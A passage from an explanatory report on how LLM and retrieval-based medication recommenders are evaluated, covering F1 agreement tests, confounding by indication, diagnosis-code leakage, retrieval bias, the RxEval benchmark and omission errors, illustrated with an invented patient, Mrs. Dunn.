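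The closest test with a more recent commercial model is the ExpRAG experiment described earlier, in which a code-based search improved GPT-5 mini's answers about discharge drugs. That experiment compared only two kinds of search, and GPT-5 mini is a smaller version of a 2025 model. None of the studies described here shows whether a leading model of late 2026 still benefits from similar patients. That would require testing the model on the same patients under four conditions: no cases, random cases, similar cases and a table of counts.

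## What agreement with recorded prescriptions can and cannot show

A high F1 score in the previous section's tests shows that a system can predict what doctors at a particular hospital prescribe. It would also show that the system gives good advice if those doctors always chose well and the system had only the information the doctors had, but neither condition holds reliably in these tests.

### What a match does show

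Agreement tests quickly identify unusable systems. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*, asked several older language models to choose from 151 medications for patients in MIMIC-III. Doctors had ordered about 23 per stay, but GPT-4 suggested 86 on average and Llama 3 suggested nearly all 151. Llama 3 still had an F1 of 0.28, so a system can reach that score on this data by suggesting nearly every medication.

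Zhao and colleagues then trained Llama 2 to answer yes or no for one medication at a time. The resulting system, LAMO, suggested about 24 medications per stay, nearly two-thirds of which were in the record, and had an F1 of 0.63. These results are reasonable evidence that LAMO's lists are plausible for those patients and use the hospital's own drug vocabulary.

Agreement is also quick to measure. A computer can score thousands of hospital stays in minutes, while a doctor has to read each record before judging a suggestion. A count of matches is often good enough for comparing two versions of a system on the same patients. The comparison is less fair when only one version copies past prescriptions, as in PACE-RAG's comparison with guidelines.

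Close agreement with recorded prescriptions at one hospital is weak evidence of close agreement at others. Zhao and colleagues tested several models on eICU, a database from more than 200 American hospitals, and all of them did worse there than on MIMIC-III. GPT-4 scored far below the best earlier recommender on MIMIC-III (0.35 against 0.58), but on eICU it came closest to LAMO. Much of the trained recommenders' advantage may therefore come from learning one hospital's habits and codes.

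Prescribing also changes over time. In the MIMIC-IV data that Zhao and colleagues prepared, the average stay had 14.4 medications in 2008–2010 and 9.5 in 2017–2019, though the mix of patients may also have changed. A model that learned the earlier habits would suggest too many drugs by the later standard, even if its medical knowledge was just as good.

### Sound alternatives and copied mistakes

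Mrs. Dunn's doctor chose levofloxacin for her pneumonia. After learning more about her reaction to penicillin, another doctor might have chosen ceftriaxone with azithromycin, since many people with a penicillin allergy tolerate ceftriaxone. Suppose a system suggests this pair and gets the other five drug classes right. Five of its seven suggested classes match the six on record, so its F1 is 10/13, or 0.77. The test counts one omission and two additions as errors, although the treatment may be as good as the recorded one.

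Now suppose her doctor mistakenly left metformin on the list, so the record has seven classes. A system that also keeps metformin gets a perfect score, while one that correctly leaves it out scores 12/13, or 0.92.

In *IngMamba*, a draft paper on a trained recommender, Fan, Li and Zhu (2026) acknowledge that retrospective tests count a prescription that differs from the recorded one as an error even when it is clinically better. Chen and colleagues give the example of metoprolol and carvedilol, since doctors can use either for heart failure. Grouping drugs into third-level classes solves that case because both are beta blockers, but it does not help when the alternatives belong to different classes.

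Mistakes in recorded prescriptions are common enough to matter. Garza and colleagues cite older research that found drug-related harm in up to 7% of hospitalized patients, and name prescribing errors as a major cause. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MiranDa*, argue that medical databases mix the best treatments with mediocre and wrong ones, and that a model trained on the most frequent combinations may fail to suggest the best ones. Neither paper estimates what share of the orders in MIMIC-IV was wrong, so there is no simple way to correct an F1 score for these errors.

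The effect of doctors' mistakes on a system's score depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. An isolated slip, such as forgetting to stop metformin once, lowers the score of nearly every system a little, because nothing in the record would lead a system to predict it. But if most doctors at a hospital order an acid-suppressing drug that their patients don't need, the drug will appear in both the retrieved cases and the answer key, and a system that copies it will score higher.

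An order does not prove that the patient took the drug. Hospital doctors often order a painkiller or a laxative "as needed", and the patient may never need it. A test based on orders still counts the drug as part of the correct answer.

F1 also gives developers little reason to include patients' allergies, the information that matters most for safety. When Zhao and colleagues removed different parts of the clinical notes from LAMO's input, removing the drugs that patients were taking on arrival hurt accuracy the most, while removing allergies made little difference. They suggest this is because most allergy lists were blank, although the average patient had 1.9 entries. Another likely reason is that an allergy rules out only one or two drugs on a list of about 23. A developer who used F1 to decide what to put in the prompt could therefore drop allergies to save space.

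### What would have happened with a different drug

A patient's record can show which antibiotic a doctor ordered and whether the patient recovered, but not what would have happened with a different antibiotic (the counterfactual outcome). Comparing patients who received different drugs is not a reliable way to find out, because those patients usually differed before treatment began.

This distortion is called confounding by indication. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and doctors give a broad-spectrum antibiotic mostly to the sickest.

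| Patients | Broad-spectrum antibiotic | Standard antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pneumonia | 64 of 320 died (20%) | 20 of 80 died (25%) |
| Mild pneumonia | 2 of 80 died (2.5%) | 26 of 520 died (5%) |
| All patients | 66 of 400 died (16.5%) | 46 of 600 died (7.7%) |

Patients who received the broad-spectrum antibiotic died less often than those who didn't, in both the severe and the mild group. But with the two groups combined, patients who received it died about twice as often, because 80% of them had severe pneumonia to begin with.

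If severity is the only relevant difference between the patients, a researcher can correct for it. The method takes the death rate for each level of severity and weights it by how common that severity is among all patients:

risk with drug a = Σ P(death | drug a, severity s) × P(severity s).

Severe cases are 40% of the total, so the risk is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2.5% = 9.5% if everyone receives the broad-spectrum antibiotic and 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 5% = 13% if everyone receives the standard one.

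A retrieval system that copied only from past patients who did well could still recommend the worse drug for some patients. In the example, most survivors received the standard antibiotic, so a system that knew only the diagnosis "pneumonia" would recommend it to everyone, including patients with severe pneumonia, who would do better with the other drug.

Causal methods can do better, but they need more than a list of diagnoses and drugs. Researchers have to define when the decision was made and exactly which choices they are comparing, including doses. They need a record of everything before the decision that influenced both the choice and the outcome, and they need patients of every relevant kind who received each treatment. If doctors had given the broad-spectrum antibiotic to every severe case, the data would contain no severe cases treated differently for comparison.

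These conditions are very hard to meet for whole drug lists. When each patient receives about a dozen of 390 classes, few patients have the same combination, so most lists may have no comparable group. Doctors also never record some of their reasons for a choice, such as an impression that a patient looked worse than the laboratory results suggested. A randomized trial avoids this last problem because it assigns treatments by chance.

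Wang and colleagues designed their recommender, MiranDa, to include outcomes. It first learns to reproduce recorded prescriptions. It then finds past patients who resemble the current one and received similar drugs, averages the length of their hospital stays to estimate the current patient's, and looks for changes to the drug list that would shorten the estimated stay.

Wang and colleagues report that the estimated length of stay differed from the real one by about 0.01 day on average. This doesn't show that individual predictions were accurate, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. Confounding by indication also remains, because sicker patients receive different drugs and stay longer. The study included only patients who left the hospital alive, so a drug combination that killed some patients and sent the others home quickly would score well because the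 deaths would not be counted.

### One list for a whole stay

The combined drug list that most MIMIC-IV tests use for a whole hospital stay may not resemble any prescription that a doctor actually intended. Suppose Mrs. Dunn continues her furosemide, metoprolol and atorvastatin, and her doctor makes these other changes:

| Day | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 | Starts levofloxacin, heparin and insulin |
| 3 | Replaces levofloxacin with ceftriaxone and azithromycin because the fever persists |
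| 4 | Stops heparin and starts pantoprazole because her stomach is bleeding |

The combined list has nine drug classes, including three antibiotics that she never took together, heparin, and the drug that treats the bleeding heparin helped cause. A system that gave exactly the right advice on day one would suggest six of these nine classes and score 12/15, or 0.80, losing points because it did not predict a treatment failure and a bleed. Recommending on day five that heparin be restarted would not lower a system's score, since heparin is on the list.

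This merging seems to matter a lot. Chen and colleagues found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.054 between orders from different times in the same stay, about the same as that of two ten-drug lists with one drug in common (1/19, or 0.053).

The 0.054 figure probably overstates how fast a patient's treatment changes. If a doctor orders metoprolol on day one and the patient takes it for a week, the drug may appear only in the first set of orders. But the result still indicates that a stay consists of many separate decisions, and a score for the combined list doesn't show which of those decisions a system would get right.

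Comparing prescriptions by drug class also misses differences in dose, such as Mrs. Dunn's reduced dose of levofloxacin, and differences between drugs in the same class, such as heparin and enoxaparin. A prescription could therefore get a perfect score even if it had the wrong dose of one drug and a dangerous substitute for another.

### Information from after the decision

Many tests also give a system information that did not exist when the doctor chose the medication. Researchers call this leakage, and it can make the system look more accurate than it would be in use.

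Discharge summaries are the most obvious source of leaked answers because they usually list the drugs a patient should take at home. A model that reads the whole summary can copy some of the prescriptions it is supposed to predict.

LAMO shows one way to reduce this. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 extract five items from each summary: the history of the present illness, past medical history, allergies, drugs on admission and drugs at discharge. They gave LAMO the first four and withheld the discharge drugs. They extracted the discharge drugs separately to keep GPT-3.5 from confusing them with the drugs on admission.

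Some leakage could remain. Zhao and colleagues define the history of the present illness to include "ongoing medical interventions", which might mention drugs that doctors started in the hospital. LAMO also receives the diagnosis and procedure codes for the current stay, and its accuracy fell significantly without them.

Diagnosis codes are a less obvious source of leakage. Staff determine them only at discharge, according to MIMIC's documentation, even though they look like information a doctor would have from the start. The guide *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* adds that the codes have no time stamps and that coders may record too few conditions or too many.

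Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how much these codes reveal by training three standard models on MIMIC-IV to predict which patients would die in the hospital from diagnosis codes alone. The best model had an AUROC of 0.976, which means it would rank a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor 97.6% of the time. It did better than published models that also used many other kinds of data.

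This was because some codes practically recorded the outcome. Codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the most informative. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, and later develops septic shock and dies. On the first day, a prediction model would have only the abdominal pain as input.

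They also reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used MIMIC. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current stay, 37 used diagnosis codes from that same stay, even though MIMIC's documentation explains when staff assign them.

The same problem applies to drugs. A code for septic shock makes drugs that raise blood pressure an easy guess, although the patient may not have been in shock on arrival. Some codes name the treatment, such as the ICD codes for "long term (current) use of insulin" and for an adverse effect of anticoagulants, the group of drugs that includes heparin. With the anticoagulant code on Mrs. Dunn's list, a model could infer that she had received a drug like heparin.

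TreatRAG, PACE-RAG and ARMED received diagnoses from the current stay in their MIMIC-IV tests. Nobody has measured how much this raised their F1 scores. The effect is probably smaller than it is for models that predict death, because many prescriptions are for chronic conditions, such as diabetes, that doctors know about from the first day.

Leakage may also make the search for similar patients look better than it would be in practice. Past patients in the retrieval pool have left the hospital, so a system can properly use their final codes. But these tests also use the current patient's final codes, so the search compares two complete lists. On the first day of a real stay, it would have to match a short, uncertain list against complete ones.

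Ramadan and colleagues recommend choosing the prediction time in advance and checking that each piece of information was in the record by then. A system could use codes from earlier stays or a time-stamped problem list, though MIMIC has no such list. Codes marked "present on admission" don't solve the problem, because staff add that mark after assigning the codes.

### Accepting a suggestion because a similar patient received it

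Garza and colleagues use a looser standard to try to avoid penalizing sound alternatives. On ordinary measures, their system did about as well on its three painkiller questions as gradient boosting, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees. The gradient boosting model used only the coded data.

| Question | F1, retrieval system | F1, gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Any opioid | 0.84 | 0.85 |
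| Opioid at a standard dose | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Non-opioid painkiller | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Garza and colleagues then calculated a "clinical consistency rate". A suggestion counts as consistent if it matches the recorded prescription, or if at least one retrieved patient with a similarity score of 0.80 or more received the suggested treatment. They call the second case a "justified deviation".

| Method | Exact match | Clinical consistency rate | Added by the looser rule |
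|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval system | 61% | 82% | 21 points |
| Gradient boosting | 59% | 78% | 19 points |
| Support vector machine | 57% | 72% | 15 points |
| Random forest | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| Logistic regression | 52% | 68% | 16 points |
| Decision tree | 48% | 65% | 17 points |

The 82% figure is weak evidence of clinical quality because the retrieved cases are used both to prompt the model and to judge whether its suggestion is acceptable. If the search returned an unsuitable case and the model copied its treatment, the rule would count the suggestion as justified. No clinician judged whether the deviations were sound.

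The rule is especially lenient for yes-or-no questions. If one sufficiently similar patient received an opioid and another did not, both answers count as consistent. This must happen often, because many retrieved patients received a different treatment from the current patient. Among the three most similar patients, 71.2% received the same treatment as the current patient, and among the ten most similar, 63.1% did.

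A rough calculation shows how easily retrieved cases could support a wrong answer. If the cases were independent, the chance that at least one of three differs from the record would be 64% (1 − 0.712³), and for ten cases it would be 99% (1 − 0.631¹⁰). The real chances are lower because patients retrieved for the same query tend to resemble each other. In the reported results, the looser rule accepted 54% of the answers that were not exact matches (21 of 39 percentage points).

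The similarity threshold probably excludes few cases, because the average similarity of the retrieved patients was between 0.83 and 0.84, above the cut-off of 0.80. The average rose from 0.831 for the top three cases to 0.844 for the top five. Adding less similar cases should lower the average, so the system may have ranked the cases by something other than this similarity score.

The conventional methods gained almost as much from the looser rule, even though they had no access to the retrieved cases, so most of the increase seems to come from the rule itself. Recalculating the rate with randomly chosen patients as the supporting cases would test this. If the rate stayed near 82%, the similar patients would be adding little to the evidence.

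### Unequal care in the retrieval pool

Garza and colleagues took their records from an earlier study of opioid and antimicrobial prescribing among insured and uninsured emergency patients. The records include race, insurance and whether the patient had housing. If doctors treated these groups differently for reasons unrelated to medical need, a retrieval system could reproduce the difference.

Wong, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Black Patients Are Administered Opioid Pain Medications Less Often*, found that Black patients received opioids less often than Hispanic and White patients during pain-related emergency visits, whatever their vital signs. Black and Hispanic patients received non-opioid painkillers more often than White patients. Opioids carry serious risks, so the patients who received them more often did not necessarily get better care. But a system that copies this pattern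 would let a patient's race influence the choice of painkiller.

In an invented example, two patients have equally painful kidney stones, but only one has insurance. The system includes insurance when it measures similarity, so it retrieves mostly insured patients for the insured patient and mostly uninsured patients for the other. Six in ten of the insured patients received an opioid, compared with four in ten of the uninsured.

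If 60% of insured patients and 40% of uninsured patients in the record received an opioid, a model that follows the majority suggests one to every insured patient and to no uninsured patient. The gap between the two groups grows from 20 percentage points to 100.

An agreement test would not detect this. The system matches the record for the 60% of insured patients who received an opioid and the 60% of uninsured patients who did not, so its accuracy is the same in both groups. A system that suggested an opioid to everyone would match the record for 60% of the insured patients and 40% of the uninsured. The test would rank this second system lower and make it look unfair to the uninsured, although it makes the same suggestion for patients with the same pain.

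Garza and colleagues include demographics both in the patient record used for the search and in the similarity score for their consistency rate. They conclude that the system "generalized effectively" to uninsured patients and patients without housing, but their published scores combine all patients. Separate scores for these groups would be useful, but as the example shows, equal accuracy would not show whether the suggestions were fair.

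Removing race and insurance from the search may not be enough. Notes can mention a shelter or a missed appointment, and the number of earlier emergency visits may also differ between the groups. A more direct test would be to change only the insurance status in a record and run the system again. If the suggested painkiller changed, the developers would know that insurance had influenced it. Fan and colleagues state that agreement with past prescriptions may reflect such disparities and that they have not checked their own system for them.

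### Testing one decision at a time

RxEval, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, removes several of these problems by testing individual prescribing decisions.

| Part of the test | Usual MIMIC-IV test | RxEval |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | All drugs in a hospital stay | Orders placed at one time |
| Input | Diagnosis codes, sometimes with earlier stays | Medical history, allergies and home drugs, followed by earlier orders, laboratory results, procedures and radiology reports in order of time |
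| Answer | A set of drug classes | Specific drugs with dose and route, chosen from a list of options |

Chen and colleagues started with 11,257 times at which doctors had placed orders. They kept only those with at least one new drug ordered in response to something that happened in the hospital. This excludes decisions made up only of routine orders and continued home drugs, which make it easy to score well on whole-stay lists. The final 1,547 questions cover 584 patients and 969 drugs.

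The correct options are the recorded orders. A language model from the GPT-5 series helped create the wrong ones:

1. The model explains a recorded order as a chain of facts and conclusions. For levofloxacin, the chain might go from an X-ray that shows pneumonia to a penicillin allergy that rules out the usual antibiotics.
2. A second prompt checks that the facts are in the record and that the reasoning is sound. If the explanation still fails after three new attempts, the researchers discard the question.
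3. The model ignores or changes one fact and chooses a drug that would then make sense. Without the allergy, it might choose amoxicillin-clavulanate.
4. Another check confirms that something in the patient's record makes this drug wrong. It also rejects options that anyone could rule out without the record, such as an antibiotic that doesn't treat pneumonia.

Because the wrong options are meant to be clearly unsuitable, the test should rarely mark a sound alternative as wrong. A physician reviewed 95 wrong options from 19 prescribing decisions and judged 92 clearly inappropriate, 3 debatable and none appropriate. This is encouraging, but the sample covered only slightly more than 1% of the benchmark's wrong options, and only one physician reviewed it.

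The physician did not check the recorded orders that serve as the correct answers. If a doctor ordered the wrong drug and the language model produced a plausible explanation for it, that drug still counts as the correct answer. The filtering may also remove good decisions when the doctor did not record the reasons for them.

Average F1 ranged from 45.18% to 77.10% across the 16 language models that Chen and colleagues tested. These scores cannot be compared with the F1 scores for whole-stay lists, because the models chose from about seven options instead of hundreds of classes. Selecting every option would give an F1 of 29% when one of six options is correct and 44% when two of seven are.

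The paper's text lists Gemini 3.1 Pro as having the highest share of questions with exactly the right set of drugs, at 46.10%. But its results table has higher figures for GPT-5 (48.70%) and GPT-5.4 (47.90%). Either way, every model made at least one mistake on more than half of the questions.

Longer prescriptions were much harder. GPT-5 got 69.2% of questions exactly right when the correct answer was one drug, but only 6.0% when it was at least seven. This matters for patients like Mrs. Dunn, whose doctor has to decide on several drugs at once.

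General medical knowledge was not enough to do well on RxEval. GPT-4o scores over 89% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, but its F1 on RxEval was 58.9%. Additional training on medical text raised the F1 of three open models by at most 2.2 points.

Patient-specific information did help. When Chen and colleagues removed the medical history, allergies and home drugs, GPT-5 Mini's F1 fell from 71.3% to 62.9%. When they removed the events in the hospital instead, it fell to 63.9%. These drops support testing systems on more than diagnosis codes. However, the model kept most of its score each time, so many questions don't seem to depend on the missing part. The paper does not report a test with both parts removed, which would show how much a model can guess from the options alone.

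RxEval reduces leakage by including only hospital events dated before the decision, but its background information comes from notes that doctors completed later. A language model extracted this information with instructions to include only what was true before admission. However, it could also include home medications from the summary of the hospital stay if it inferred that the patient had used them before admission. If that inference was wrong, the background information could reveal a drug that doctors had just started.

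RxEval's format also leaves out parts of prescribing. It tests only the choice of which listed drugs to order, while a doctor has to think of a suitable drug without a short list and may have to decide that the patient should stop taking one. Its data come from a single American hospital and don't show whether patients would have done better with another choice.

The newest models in RxEval's published results are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Companies have since released stronger models, and scores have risen quickly between generations, with GPT-5 scoring 12.9 points higher than GPT-4o. Current models may do considerably better than 77.10%. RxEval has not yet been used to test retrieval from similar patients. Its questions would suit such a test if the retrieved records came from other patients and showed only what their doctors knew at a comparable point in the stay.

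## Safety analyses of omitted conditions and missed changes

A drug list can match most of the recorded prescription and still leave one of the patient's conditions untreated. This is an error of omission, which means failing to treat a condition, start a needed drug or mention a needed check. A list can also keep a drug that has become harmful, such as Mrs. Dunn's metformin. Doctors can easily miss both errors because each drug on the list may seem reasonable.

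### One omission, step by step

Suppose Mrs. Dunn also has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots in the heart and then a stroke. A cardiologist found it three years ago and prescribed apixaban, an anticoagulant. A surgeon stopped the apixaban before an operation, and nobody restarted it. Her heartbeat is regular today, and only the cardiologist's old letter mentions atrial fibrillation.

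Doctors estimate stroke risk in atrial fibrillation with the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score. Mrs. Dunn gets one point each for heart failure, diabetes, being aged 65 to 74, and being a woman. With a total of 4, she should normally take an anticoagulant unless there is a reason not to, such as a recent serious bleed.

PACE-RAG could lose the apixaban at any of five steps:

1. **Input.** The model receives the current record and at most three earlier visits, so it may never see the letter.
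2. **Query.** Even if a coder had put atrial fibrillation on the current list, PACE-RAG searches for at most two phrases, and its instructions favor acute problems. "Pneumonia" and "heart failure, unspecified" would probably take both places.
3. **Retrieved cases.** Patients who match those phrases may not have atrial fibrillation, so they would have no reason to take apixaban.
4. **Extraction.** If one of them did take it, it was probably a long-term drug. The instructions tell the model to ignore drugs that patients were already taking.
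5. **Revision.** If the model's own draft included apixaban, the revision would remove it, because a new drug needs a precedent among the extracted drugs.

The written explanation would not show that a condition had no drug, because it gives reasons only for the drugs on the list. The revision log would show apixaban as "removed" only if the draft had included it.

The usual scoring would not reveal it either, because apixaban and heparin share the third-level class B01A and Mrs. Dunn's list already has heparin. The test would count the class as correct, even though a low dose of heparin while she is in bed does not replace long-term treatment for atrial fibrillation.

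Allowing more phrases made little difference to PACE-RAG's F1 on the Parkinson's notes. But a MIMIC-IV stay has about 13 diagnoses on average, so two phrases cover only about a sixth of them. ARMED's narrower searches could include a separate query for atrial fibrillation, but only if the diagnosis is listed and the first search finds weak matches.

### Drugs continued, stopped and added

The PACE-RAG paper has the most direct evidence on missed changes. Huh and colleagues compared three methods' decisions about individual drugs with doctors' decisions. The table shows how often each method matched the doctor's decision.

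| Doctor's decision | No similar patients | TreatRAG | PACE-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's: continue | 85.16% | 98.61% | 99.85% |
| Parkinson's: stop | 18.75% | 3.47% | 1.39% |
| Parkinson's: add | 5.43% | 15.84% | 0.90% |
| MIMIC-IV: continue | 49.45% | 43.08% | 93.40% |
| MIMIC-IV: stop | 59.92% | 61.38% | 7.78% |
| MIMIC-IV: add | 0.43% | 1.04% | 1.54% |

On the Parkinson's data, PACE-RAG kept nearly every drug that doctors continued, but it missed about 99% of the stops and 99% of the additions. Its high F1 on these patients is therefore weak evidence that it can recognize when treatment should change.

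The paper also gives an overall accuracy for drugs the patient was already taking, which makes it possible to work out how often doctors continued a drug. If c is the share they continued, then

overall accuracy = c × accuracy on continued drugs + (1 − c) × accuracy on stopped drugs.

PACE-RAG's overall accuracy was 89.99% on the Parkinson's data and 63.67% on MIMIC-IV, so c, the share of drugs that doctors continued, is about 90% and 65% respectively. A rule that keeps every drug is right exactly when the doctor continues the drug, so its overall accuracy equals c. PACE-RAG did no better than this rule on the Parkinson's data and slightly worse on MIMIC-IV.

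For every 1,000 current drugs on MIMIC-IV, the percentages work out as follows:

| Result per 1,000 current drugs | TreatRAG | PACE-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, as the doctor did (of 653) | 281 | 610 |
| Dropped, though the doctor continued it | 372 | 43 |
| Dropped, as the doctor did (of 347) | 213 | 27 |
| Kept, though the doctor stopped it | 134 | 320 |

TreatRAG matched many more of doctors' decisions to stop a drug than PACE-RAG did, but mostly because it dropped so many drugs. It dropped 61% of the drugs that doctors stopped and 57% of those they continued. PACE-RAG dropped 8% and 7%, so neither method was good at identifying which drugs to stop.

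The low figures for additions on MIMIC-IV are harder to interpret. In another of the paper's analyses, TreatRAG found 19% of the recorded drugs on first stays, where every drug is new, but in this one it matched only 1% of additions. The paper does not explain the difference, so these percentages may depend on how they were calculated.

Keeping a stable set of drugs is often correct. Doctors continued nine in ten of the Parkinson's drugs, and suddenly stopping some of them, such as levodopa, can be dangerous. Removing a needed drug is also an error of omission. In MIMIC-IV, many of the recorded stops may reflect short treatments from an earlier hospital stay.

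This is a good argument for making "continue" the default, but a doctor can renew an existing medication list without a language model. A system would be most useful at the visits where something should change, and PACE-RAG rarely matched the doctor's changes. Huh and colleagues conclude that predicting changes remains difficult and that no method was best at every type of change.

Omissions matter most for patients with long drug lists. In MIMIC-IV stays with more than 15 recorded drugs, even the best of three methods missed about two-thirds of the drugs. PACE-RAG found 34%, TreatRAG 21%, and the language model without similar patients 15%.

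### Unsupported removals

Huh and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether the patient's note, recent drugs and retrieved cases supported each change that a system made.

| Change without support | TreatRAG | PACE-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Additions | 639 (4.3%) | 631 (4.4%) |
| Removals | 4,821 (32.4%) | 724 (5.1%) |

Each of the four counts, with its percentage, implies a total of 14,000 to 15,000, so the 5.1% is probably a share of all the drugs GPT-4o considered, not of PACE-RAG's removals. The paper does not name the dataset, but it is almost certainly MIMIC-IV, because TreatRAG removed very few drugs on the Parkinson's data.

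PACE-RAG made about a seventh as many unsupported removals as TreatRAG, but it also removed far fewer drugs overall. By the calculation above, TreatRAG removed 585 of every 1,000 current drugs and PACE-RAG removed 70, about an eighth as many. If both analyses used the same patients, PACE-RAG made fewer unsupported removals because it removed fewer drugs, not because its removals were better supported.

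This test also cannot detect when a harmful drug stays on the list. A system that never removed anything would make no unsupported removals, even if it kept metformin for every patient with failing kidneys. A fairer test would also have GPT-4o, or preferably a clinician, check whether the record supports each decision to continue a drug.

### Rare diagnoses and rarely used drugs

Similar patients are hardest to find for someone with a rare condition. In the MIMIC-IV data that Liu and colleagues prepared, 9,699 of the 25,809 diagnoses appeared in fewer than 50 patients each. About 14% of all patients (25,524 people) had at least one of these rare diagnoses.

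The table gives the published F1 scores for these patients, first without retrieval and then with TreatRAG.

| Patients with the diagnosis | BioGPT | BioMistral | Phi-3 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 0.10 → 0.33 | 0.14 → 0.23 | 0.08 → 0.12 | 0.23 → 0.23 |
| Fewer than 100 | 0.14 → 0.33 | 0.27 → 0.27 | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.25 → 0.26 |
| Fewer than 200 | 0.15 → 0.34 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.09 → 0.12 | 0.26 → 0.28 |

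Two of the BioMistral entries must be wrong. For the rarest diagnoses, the paper reports F1 scores of 0.14 and 0.23 and Jaccard similarities of 0.22 and 0.35. F1 cannot be lower than Jaccard similarity for the same list, so its average cannot be lower either. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the columns, in which case F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.35.

TreatRAG shows no gain in F1 in two of the twelve comparisons, although Liu and colleagues write that it does better in every setting. BioGPT's large gain is encouraging, but some of it may come from learning to write valid drug codes.

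These scores also cover the patient's whole drug list. Someone with a rare disease usually has common conditions too, and a system can score well by suggesting drugs for those while omitting the drugs for the rare disease. Researchers would have to check separately whether the system suggested those drugs to detect the omission.

Kang and colleagues come closer to this by scoring rarely used drugs separately. They divided the drug classes in MIMIC-III into four equal groups by how often doctors had ordered them. The table shows F1 scores for the rarest and most common groups and for all drugs together.

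| Method | Rarest quarter | Most common quarter | All drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.035 | 0.686 | 0.649 |
| RAREMed (trained recommender) | 0.052 | 0.725 | 0.697 |
| COGNet (trained recommender) | 0.158 | 0.730 | 0.679 |
| GPT-5 | 0.097 | 0.470 | 0.448 |
| GenRxR (Kang and colleagues) | 0.206 | 0.735 | 0.689 |

RAREMed had the highest overall score of any method but almost completely failed on the rarest drugs. This failure barely affected its overall score because common drugs make up most of each list.

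GenRxR tries to make up for the shortage of examples by generating artificial patient records. For each drug, GPT-4o receives the records of three patients who never took it, picks the patient for whom the drug would be most plausible, and rewrites that patient's diagnoses, procedures and other drugs to fit. A smaller model then trains on the real and artificial records and learns to suggest the rarest drugs first. Without the artificial records and a related training step, F1 on the rarest quarter of drugs was 0.154.

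A licensed expert trying to tell the invented records from real ones was correct on 45% of 100 records, when guessing would give about 50%. This suggests that the records look realistic, but not that the drug would have helped the patient. Even with the invented records, the model makes many mistakes on rare drugs (F1 of 0.206).

Methods that retrieve similar patients have the same shortage of examples, although none of the methods in this comparison does so. If 1% of similar patients received a drug, the chance that at least one of seven chosen at random received it is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%. In the other 93% of searches, PACE-RAG's rule about precedents would stop the model from adding the drug, even if its draft correctly included it.

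### Facts that models overlook

Putting a fact in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will use it. In RxEval, the benchmark of individual prescribing decisions, Chen and colleagues describe four mistakes by leading models of early 2026:

| Model | Fact in the record | Drug it chose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Allergy to heparin | Enoxaparin, a closely related drug |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blood sugar already high | Concentrated sugar solution |
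| GPT-5.4 | High creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function | Magnesium sulfate, which the kidneys clear |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High blood pressure caused by alcohol withdrawal | Labetalol, which lowers blood pressure |

The first two cases required the model only to detect the fact, while the other two also required it to infer what the fact meant. The last case could also involve an omission, because lowering the patient's blood pressure does not treat the withdrawal.

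Chen and colleagues then tested whether repeating the patient's allergy list at the end of the prompt would stop models from choosing drugs on it. Two smaller models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had made this mistake in 137 cases. With the list repeated, they avoided it in 117 (85%). The models could apparently identify the drugs as unsuitable but had not used information from earlier in a long prompt. The researchers did not test this change on GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

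The same benchmark shows how often models omit correct drugs that are among the options. On average, GPT-5 selected 69% of the correct drugs, GPT-5.4 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Gemini 3 Flash selected 86% but also chose more wrong drugs, so its F1 was slightly below GPT-5's. A hospital that worries most about omissions might rank these models in a different order from their F1 scores.

Longer records made the task harder for most models. Questions from early in a hospital stay included an average of 7.7 events, such as laboratory tests and orders, compared with 30.7 for late questions. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 fell from 75.1% on early questions to 68.3% on late ones, while GPT-5's hardly changed. Adding retrieved patients' records makes the prompt even longer, which could give the model useful examples but also make it more likely to miss a fact about the current patient.

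### How often omissions could cause harm

F1 does not measure how serious an error is. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) estimated how much harm an error could do. They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Three physicians rated each possible action, such as a test, a drug or a referral, for whether it was appropriate and how badly a wrong decision about it could harm the patient. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

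In the latest results, from 2026, the researchers tested 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature and guidelines. If a doctor had followed the advice exactly, the patient could have suffered severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of even the weakest system.

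These figures do not measure how often hospital prescriptions omit drugs, because the cases are outpatient questions and many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Still, the results are good evidence that a safety test should count omissions separately and weight them by possible harm.

The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error. This supports retrieval from medical literature and guidelines, but it does not show that retrieving the records of similar patients would have the same effect.

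The STOPP/START criteria are a more specific test of prescribing for older patients. START lists drugs that patients with certain conditions should usually receive, and STOPP lists drugs they should usually avoid. The 2023 version has 57 START and 133 STOPP criteria, according to *Deprescribing*, an article about reducing harmful medication.

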